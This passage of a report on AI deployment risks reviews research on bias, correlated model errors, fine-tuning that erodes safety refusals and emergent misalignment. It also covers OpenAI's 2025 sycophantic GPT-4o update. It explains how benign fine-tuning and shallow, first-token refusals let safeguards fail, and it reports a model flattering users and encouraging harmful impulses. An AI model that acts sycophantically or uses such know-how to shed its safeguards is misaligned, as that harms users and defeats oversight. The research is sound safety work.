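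Sivakumar and colleagues claim only a correlation, whereas Steed and colleagues altered the model and observed the effects. Neither team used a model released after 2024. On this evidence, a firm that relies on instructions should assume it has inherited the model's stereotypes, and a firm that fine-tunes should examine its own data at least as closely as the base model.

### Who should find out what

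*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this unsettled evidence. It argues that a model's fairness depends on what people use the model for. If a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with African American speakers, the consequences are much worse in a courtroom transcript than in someone's private notes. A developer that does not know the eventual use cannot say in advance which outcomes would be fair.

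Raman and colleagues also warn that removing bias can make a model less useful. A language model can help to find clauses in some old American property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. A model that its developer has "debiased" to avoid racist language may no longer be able to do this, though Raman and colleagues did not test this possibility. The danger seems greatest if the developer filters racist text out of the training data, since the model then has less chance to learn what such clauses look like. A model trained not to write racist language may still be able to recognise it in a deed.

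Raman and colleagues therefore give developers, including companies that distribute other firms' models, two main duties. The first is to study how decisions during development affect later uses, especially which biases survive fine-tuning. A developer that cannot afford this research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it. The second is to disclose which firms use the model and for what. Without that information, an investigator who finds discrimination in a product may be unable to tell whether it came from the base model, a later modification or misuse, and the developer and the firm using the model can blame each other.

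Deployers, who are closer to the users, should disclose what they use the model for, how they personalise its answers and which social groups their users belong to. The last of these can endanger people, such as non-citizens, so Raman and colleagues would allow deployers to restrict it to auditors and public agencies. Deployers should also test for unfairness in the setting where they use the product. The paper sorts eight kinds of evaluation by when they happen, what data they use and who runs them:

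| Stage and data | Run internally | Run by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment, synthetic data | Benchmarks | Bug bounty |
| Before deployment, natural data | Tests on historical data | Compliance audit |
| After deployment, synthetic data | Simulations | Public red teaming |
| After deployment, natural data | A/B testing | Incident reporting |

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find faults. Red teaming means trying to provoke bad behaviour, and A/B testing means giving different users different versions of a product and comparing the results. Synthetic data let a tester change one detail at a time, such as a name, while natural data show what happens with real people and documents.

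Even two evaluations in the same cell can detect different problems. Incident reporting and outside audits of past records both use natural data after deployment. Incident reporting depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong, and a rejected job applicant rarely learns how the software treated other applicants. An audit can reveal a pattern that no single person would have reported.

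One can object that this, like the division of testing that Weidinger and colleagues propose, asks too little of developers, given how much they know about their models. Developers are also partly responsible for the lack of knowledge that the scheme starts from, because outsiders cannot study the effects of training data they are not allowed to see. Raman and colleagues do not currently ask developers to disclose those data. Their reasons are that companies often treat the data as proprietary and that researchers do not yet know how to interpret them well enough to judge fairness.

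Raman and colleagues answer that they do not mean to absolve developers, who keep a good deal of control and should meet strong standards for transparency and reducing harm. Developers should also fix obvious problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive. But many harms appear only when a model is put to a particular use, so developers cannot prevent them alone.

This is a fair account of where the harms come from, but the proposed standards are vague. Raman and colleagues do not say what should happen if a developer studies a subtle bias, confirms that it reaches customers and sells the model anyway. This gap matters most for firms that can change the model's instructions but cannot retrain it, because Sivakumar and colleagues found no instruction that reliably removed the bias.

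### When every system fails the same person

Disclosing customers would also help to show where several institutions are using the same model on the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenisation for the tendency of separate systems to fail the same individuals, and give hiring as an example. In 2021, HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, had about 700 corporate customers, including over 30 of the 100 largest American companies. If they all used the same software and criteria, an applicant it rejected at one company would be rejected at all of them.

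For k systems with failure rates f₁, f₂, …, fₖ, Bommasani and colleagues measure

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

The denominator is the share expected if the failures were independent, so H = 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of loan applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly refuse 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of applicants, or 1 in 1,000. If the banks used the same model on the same information, all three would wrongly refuse the same 100 applicants in every 1,000, and H would be 100. Each bank would still measure an error rate of 10%, so no bank could detect the overlap from its own tests.

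Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components raise H, the measure of how much different models' failures overlap. Using census and credit records, they trained sets of models for different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance. In some sets, all the models were trained on the same people's records, while in others each model was trained on different people's. Sharing the records generally raised H, although not in every comparison, while error rates stayed nearly identical. In the census data, failures overlapped more for individuals than for racial groups, where H stayed close to 1, the level expected by chance. A deployer could therefore compare its error rates by race, find no worrying differences and still fail people whom every other deployer also fails.

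Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. The researchers used CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, to build models that detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. These models failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect CLIP's much broader training kept the models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

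In language models, the result depended on the method of adaptation. Bommasani and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to four text-classification tasks and compared failures by gender. H, which measures how much failures across tasks fall on the same group, was highest when they froze RoBERTa and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. It was lower with full fine-tuning, but also with a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged. Products that share a base model can therefore reject the same person repeatedly, but knowing that they share one is not enough to predict how often this will happen.

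### Different models that make the same mistakes

An employer might still have the problem if it chooses a different model from its competitors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

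Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But on the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

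Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, stood out for giving the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a customer could have bought both for variety without knowing that it would gain almost none.

Taking a vote among several models is not a reliable remedy either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although the best single model scored 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Shared errors also weaken tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself, which inflates the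 scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company. A deployer that tests its product this way needs some answers that people have checked.

To see what shared errors could do to job applicants, Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 real CVs against job descriptions. They then simulated up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interviews. If the firms chose at random, the share without an interview from any of the 20 would be

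0.75²⁰ = 0.3%

When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants were left without an interview. Some of them may have been plainly unsuited to the job, so these rejections were not necessarily all unjust. But even with a variety of models, far more people went without an interview than if the decisions had been independent.

The results were different in a second simulation, where 60 applicants applied to 30 firms that could each hire only one person. When all the firms shared a single model, successful applicants got jobs nearer the top of their own lists of preferred jobs, because the favoured few had several offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending out many applications. Applicants who applied to 30 firms were about twice as likely to find a job as those who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.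 But the average for job preferences counts only people who were hired, and at least half of the applicants could not be, because there were only 30 jobs.

Employers can also be worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any of them would otherwise use. In Kim's simulation, a single shared model was worse at matching the strongest candidates to jobs than any other arrangement with language models. The best results came from using the latest model from each of five companies, although the errors of these models were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. Accuracy and variety both helped, and a firm that picks a worse model just to be different may gain nothing.

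New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but an audit of one employer's software cannot show whether the applicants it rejects are getting interviews elsewhere. Measuring that requires tracking the same applicants across several employers, and privacy rules may make those records difficult to obtain. Comparing the models is easier, and Kim and colleagues suggest that organisations that run public leaderboards should use the answers they already collect to track which models make the same mistakes.

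## What fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

Some flaws, such as a tendency to stereotype or invent sentences, are already present when a developer releases a model. Fine-tuning can add another by disabling a safeguard that worked at release, even when the downstream developer trains the model only on harmless data such as meeting summaries.

Many firms can fine-tune a general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several of Google's Gemini models as models that customers could fine-tune through the companies' own services. Anyone could download and retrain Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Some people remove safeguards on purpose, and the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* quotes a researcher who doubts that current defences can protect a publicly released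 model from them. A well-meaning firm can also remove some of these safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes a model.

### Harmless training data and harmful answers

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the accidental loss of safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and the Llama model also on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. They trained each model on the data once, using the officially recommended settings for Llama.

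Before and after the training, the team gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
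| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 2 gave 53 seriously harmful answers out of 330, up from one. The rates before fine-tuning differ between datasets because each dataset has its own standard instructions, which the model reads before every request. Those instructions stayed the same before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot have caused the rise.

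The model generally lost more of its safety training when the team made larger adjustments at each training step or used fewer examples per step. The loss also varied by topic, and requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the worst affected. A bank that looked only at the average across all 11 categories could underestimate the change in the one that concerns it most.

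Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons why fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. The model may lose some of what it learned earlier as it learns something new. Or the new data may conflict with the old, because a dataset of only helpful answers contains no examples of when to refuse.

If the second reason is right, adding refusals to the training data should help, and it did to a limited extent. With 250 refusals mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after training was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. The rate was 19.7% with 500 refusals and 22.1% with 1,000, which is still four times the original rate. Screening the customer's data for harmful content, which OpenAI already did, helps even less here because the data contains none.

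Alpaca and Dolly cover a broad range of instructions, but most firms fine-tune for narrower tasks. A year later, some of the same researchers tested three narrower tasks in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, write database queries or solve school mathematics problems. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after the summaries, 15.4% after the queries and 3.3% after the mathematics. The rate for Google's Gemma 1.1 7B started at 1.8% and ended between 2.0% and 2.9% on all three.

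The same set of conversation summaries did serious damage to one model and almost none to another of about the same size. The difference presumably comes from how the two developers built their models, but a customer choosing between them would have had no way to see the cause. The customer also could not have relied on another firm's test of a different base model.

How much the loss matters also depends on the product. Staff who use a tool to summarise their own meetings may never send it a harmful request, and a separate filter could block the answer if they did. Qi and colleagues give a more worrying example, a chatbot for high-school students whose builder trusts the original safety training and does not check whether it still works after fine-tuning.

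These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the loss in a current model. The effect still occurs, though. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, in three models that process sound, fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers had filtered the recordings rather than using a typical sample, so this result is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary firm should expect.

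### Safety training that reaches only the first few words

The 2024 paper also suggests why safety training is so easy to disturb. Safety-trained models tend to refuse in set phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Because each token depends on those before it, an answer that opens with one of these phrases usually continues as a refusal.

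The opening words of an answer can strongly affect whether a model complies with a harmful request, even if the model has had no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. Making its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore achieve a good test result by changing little more than the opening words of a model's answers.

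Suppose h is a harmful answer to a request x, h₁ is its first token and h₂₊ is the rest. The probability of the whole answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂₊ | x, h₁)

As an invented example, suppose safety training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first word to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that word, at 0.9. The model then gives the answer less than once in a thousand attempts. If fine-tuning on helpful replies raises the first probability to 0.2, the model gives the answer 18% of the time, even though the second probability hasn't changed. A test that only counts refusals would not have shown how much the safeguard depended on the first word.

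To see whether real models work like this, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions at each position k in a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D_k = KL( P_safe(· | x, h₁ … h_{k−1}) ‖ P_base(· | x, h₁ … h_{k−1}) )

which is zero when two models make identical predictions about the next token and grows as the predictions diverge. For both Llama and Gemma, D_k was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

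The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People writing example answers do not start to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. When developers instead reward the model for its own answers, nearly all its answers to harmful requests already open with a refusal, so the model is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a harmful start.

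The team's first remedy was to supply the missing examples. They built 256 in which a harmful request received either a plain refusal or an answer that began harmfully, for up to 100 tokens, and then turned into a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these, together with ordinary requests and the model's own earlier answers to preserve its usefulness. When an answer already began with five harmful tokens, the original model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases and the retrained model in 2.8%. The retrained model also lost less of its safety than the original when the team later fine-tuned both on harmless data. Retraining lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 51.8% to 49.5% in a general test of helpfulness.

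Only someone who trains the model before release, or retrains it before adapting it, can use that remedy. The second remedy changes the fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards each token of the example answer with equal weight. The modified version multiplies the push at position t by

w_t = 2σ( β_t × [log P_original(token) − log P_new(token)] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At the start, the new model is identical to the original, so the bracket is zero and w_t is 1. As the new model becomes more likely than the original to produce a token, w_t falls and learning at that position slows. The constant β_t sets how quickly this happens. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once the new model is ten times as likely as the original to produce a given token, learning is at 2% of its normal strength at the third position but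 still at 89% at the thirtieth. The model can therefore learn the new task in the body of its answers while its opening words stay close to the original's.

For Llama 2, this constraint kept the rate of harmful answers at 3.2% after training on conversation summaries, compared with 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. For database queries, the rates were 3.2% and 15.4%. The summaries and queries were almost as good as those from ordinary fine-tuning. In mathematics, however, accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%, a noticeable loss on a task where ordinary fine-tuning had done little damage to safety. Gemma improved little because it had little safety to regain. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could apply the constraint to every customer's training, but a firm that downloads the weights would have to choose to use it.

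This experiment supports the explanation better than the divergence measurements do, because the researchers intervened on the opening tokens and most of the harm disappeared. Other causes are still possible, and several could operate at once. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several that other researchers have proposed. For example, refusals may depend on a small part of the network, or the model may slip back towards what it learned in pretraining because pretraining used much more data.

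Developers can also make safety training deeper by changing the order of the material. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training three models in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as a standard method, and still 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. That should help with the weakness that Qi and colleagues found, but a firm would still want to see the model's refusal rate after fine-tuning on the firm's own data.

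### Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also alter behaviour unrelated to refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained on a narrow task could become misaligned on unrelated subjects, meaning that they behaved in ways their developers had tried to prevent. They called this emergent misalignment, and a journal version of the paper followed in 2026. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with security holes, then asked it open-ended questions about power, harm and social issues. The model's answers could be broadly misaligned, although the training had contained only code.

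A model fine-tuned on bad data may still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so a firm that reran a standard set of harmful requests after fine-tuning could get a reassuring result and miss the change in its behaviour. The firm could also supply the bad data unintentionally. For instance, a software company might train a coding assistant on its own archive, and some of that code would probably be insecure.

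Later experiments used bad advice instead of bad code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. In each copy, they identified the five attention heads most closely linked to misaligned answers and replaced their contributions with those of the same heads in the original model. The rate of misaligned answers to open questions fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. Changing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had less effect. Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies, which suggests that different kinds of bad advice act partly through the same components.

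Those rates come from datasets made up of bad advice, so they do not measure the effect of a few bad examples in an otherwise sound dataset. They also come from one small model, and the effect varies widely between models.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 12 open models with a useful control. Each model was fine-tuned once on insecure code and once on secure code, and the effect is the difference between the two alignment scores:

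effect = score after secure code − score after insecure code

Any change caused by fine-tuning on code in general should cancel out. For 11 of the 12 models, the experiment has results from two runs with different random starting points. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a clear effect in both. Three more showed a clear effect in one run, and the other seven, including both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, showed no consistent effect. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the difference changed sign between runs.

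The two models with a consistent effect are among the largest in the set, but size alone does not explain the results. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same 671 billion parameters, gave an inconsistent result, and gpt-oss-120B showed no clear effect while the smaller Llama-3.1-70B did in one run. Developers' earlier choices also seem to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. If this holds up, a developer might be able to warn customers about weak spots before those customers fine-tune the model.

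It is also unclear how deep the change goes. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers induced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, as others had, then appeared to reverse it almost immediately with a few good examples. The quick recovery depended on superficial features of the training data. When the researchers evened out those features while keeping the meaning the same, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. They conclude that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect how researchers build their datasets and tests. This is somewhat reassuring about the underlying model, but less so for customers, who receive the bad answers whatever their cause.

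It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the leading commercial models of 2026. Researchers mostly study models whose weights they can download, and among those they choose models that are convenient to test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), for example, tests the newest suitable models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families as of September 2026. It leaves out models above 70 billion parameters and those with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each token, because fine-tuning affects that design differently. As a result, the Meta and Mistral models it tests are less capable than those companies' flagships. It also switches off the models' step-by-step reasoning. These are sensible controls, but they mean the paper does not test what happens when a firm fine-tunes a flagship with reasoning switched on.

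### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Refusals change a model's behaviour but leave its knowledge in place. If a developer removes dangerous material from the pretraining data, the model has much less to reveal when the refusals fail.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, filtering was over ten times as effective at resisting deliberate retraining as defences that developers add later, without a significant loss of performance. The institute adds that Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones.

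In a 2025 talk, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, put the gain from curating training data at about tenfold. But current techniques resist only "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of training intended to defeat them (Casper, 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). Someone who has the missing material and enough computing power can still teach it to the model.

Most downstream developers will never train a model on the knowledge that was filtered out of its original training data. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on appointment letters, for example, may weaken its refusals but should not restore the missing knowledge about weapons. For ordinary fine-tuning, this is the main advantage of filtering over safety training, because the developer does not have to preserve the filter's effect or even know that the filter exists.

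Filtering a subject out of the training data does not stop a model from reading about it later, so retrieval could put the dangerous information back. The developer must also decide in advance what counts as dangerous. This is feasible for a technical subject such as biological weapons, but harder for fraud, harassment and bad medical advice, which draw on ordinary knowledge that a useful model needs. Qi and colleagues add that a model trained mostly on suitable text may still produce harmful behaviour by generalising from it, although stricter selection could make that behaviour less severe. Removing too much could also leave specialised users with a worse tool, as in the example of racist clauses in old property deeds.

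### Who should test the adapted model

A developer's safety tests apply to the model it released. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model can pass its evaluation and then be modified into versions that would fail, with no mechanism to evaluate those versions before people use them. If the developer runs the fine-tuning itself, as OpenAI does for GPT-4.1, it can at least examine the result and withdraw access. A developer that publishes the weights may never learn that a modified version exists.

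In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider how policymakers should respond to the risks created when firms modify a model, including by fine-tuning. As with social bias, neither the original developer nor the downstream developer is well placed to manage the risk alone. The downstream developer may know too little about the original model, and the original developer cannot foresee every modification.

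Policymakers could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test a modified model for dangerous capabilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on the developer that made the change. But these developers range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, their number is growing, and a uniform rule would burden the smallest most. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any such duties to developers whose changes could raise risk to an unacceptable level.

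A regulator could instead make the original developers responsible for limiting what others can do to their models, or for building in safeguards that survive modification. There are far fewer of these companies, and they have more money. However, they might respond by forbidding useful changes, and the regulator might be unable to step in when their safeguards failed. Voluntary guidance and a clearer account of how existing liability law applies would burden firms least, but might not reduce the risk enough.

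Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both original and downstream developers, and including modification risks in any regulation of the original developers. They would add targeted duties for downstream developers if those measures left too much risk. This order makes sense for the most dangerous capabilities, where one developer's precautions can protect against thousands of modified versions, but less so for the accidental loss of refusals. The Llama and Gemma results show that the damage depends on the combination of model and training data, and only the downstream developer has both.

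The downstream developer can also detect a large loss cheaply. Llama 2 gave seriously harmful answers to 16.1% of requests after training on Alpaca. If a firm had tried just 20 requests chosen at random from the same set, the chance of seeing at least one such answer would have been

1 − (1 − 0.161)²⁰ = 97%

Detecting Whisper's rare invented text takes hundreds of clips, but anyone who tests for a loss of this size is unlikely to miss it. Smaller losses require more requests, and the firm should run the same requests on the original model to know what has changed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for the documents that accompany a model. The checklist covers whether the developer of a modified model compared its safety with the base model's and ran regression tests for any decline. It also covers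 the size of the test set and whether people or another model judged the answers, which would help a buyer tell a serious test from a token one. To catch emergent misalignment, the firm would need to add open-ended questions outside its own field.

The original developer should still do part of this work, because it can try common kinds of fine-tuning before release and tell customers how much safety the model lost. Few developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, seem to evaluate them with modification in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research institute RAND, examined 37 families of these models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The review argues that existing evaluation practices mostly assume the developer keeps control of the weights, and do not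 account for the particular risks of releasing them. It proposes four approaches that would account for those risks. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

A model that fails these criteria may still be safe, but a firm building on it should not assume that anyone has checked how it behaves after changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the RAND review, among others, as evidence that developers seldom test open-weight models under the worst modifications that others might make. It adds that researchers do not yet know how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

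OpenAI attempted such a test for gpt-oss-120b and asked METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to review its method. OpenAI limited the review to catastrophic risks and to changes it could make within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations. A test like this can show whether a determined group could turn the model into a serious weapon. A school that fine-tunes the same model on its course materials would learn nothing from it about how often the resulting chatbot will answer a pupil's harmful request.

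Independent testers cannot easily fill the gap either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face host too many models for anyone to examine closely. New ones arrive constantly, they differ in design, and tests that involve further fine-tuning use a lot of computing power. An outside body could more realistically fine-tune each popular base model on a few standard tasks, such as summarising conversations, and publish the refusal rates before and after. A firm choosing between Llama 2 and Gemma would then know which was likely to need more checking.

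## A training reward that made GPT-4o too agreeable

Developers keep training their models after release, so a model's behaviour can change even for a firm that never fine-tunes it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the failure in two posts.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the pursuit of human approval, in which a model may exploit the quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of improving them. Flattery is the mildest form. In its second, longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled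 after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that one user shared a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication. People share the most striking examples, and OpenAI gave no figure for how common such answers were.

### How user ratings entered the reward

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, the company fine-tuned a pretrained model on examples of ideal answers, then used reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover questions such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its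 models should behave. In simplified form,

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight that OpenAI gives it. OpenAI has not disclosed the weights in either post, and its real method may be more complicated.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the update as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can rate an answer seconds after reading it, long before they find out whether the advice was good.

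As an invented example, suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model can reply frankly or with flattery. The primary signal scores the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are

frank reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

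With w at 20%, the frank reply scores 0.74 and the flattering reply scores 0.66. Once w passes one-third, the flattering reply scores higher, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary signal still favours the frank reply.

The example also helps explain why OpenAI did not notice the problem earlier. The update combined the new signal with other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose two changes each effectively raised w from 20% to 30%. Tested separately, either would leave the frank reply ahead by 0.71 to 0.69. Together they would raise w to 40%, and the flattering reply would win by 0.72 to 0.68.

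OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post describes an experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* offers some support, citing work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants and concluded that it probably came from how developers train such models. That makes human ratings a likely cause of sycophancy in general, but it does not show how much of the April change came from the new signal.

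### What the tests before release showed

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test that followed, a small number of ChatGPT users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable with ordinary ones. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and the Model Spec discouraged the behaviour.

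The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also become part of the training reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to finding the fault. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their vague unease against good test results, and it released the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The choice was harder than it looks now, because a company can't hold back every update that makes a tester uneasy. A test that counted sycophantic answers would have given managers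 a number to compare with the other results.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had clearly shown problems with the model's behaviour. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

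The Decoder also reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said prompting cannot simply switch off sycophancy once training has built it into a model's weights. OpenAI's actions fit this view, since it changed the instructions first but still replaced the model. A firm building on the model could also have changed its own instructions, but only OpenAI could restore the old weights.

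### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its general release. The company also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

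Neither post contains the new sycophancy tests or a promise to publish them. By mid-May 2025, OpenAI had opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, where it posted detailed results of its standard safety tests for GPT-4.1 (*OpenAI's Model Release Notes*). Results help a customer choose between models, but the customer needs the test cases and scoring rules to check its own product, because the product's instructions may make the model more or less agreeable.

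OpenAI's record since then is mixed. In June 2025, it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Its tests before release had again failed to catch a faulty update. OpenAI has also been inconsistent about explaining limitations. It listed some for an update to ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025. But in its release notes for updates to the Instant models in February, March and May 2026, it described improvements in tone and style and mentioned no known weaknesses in the models' behaviour.

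### Whether firms using the API received the update

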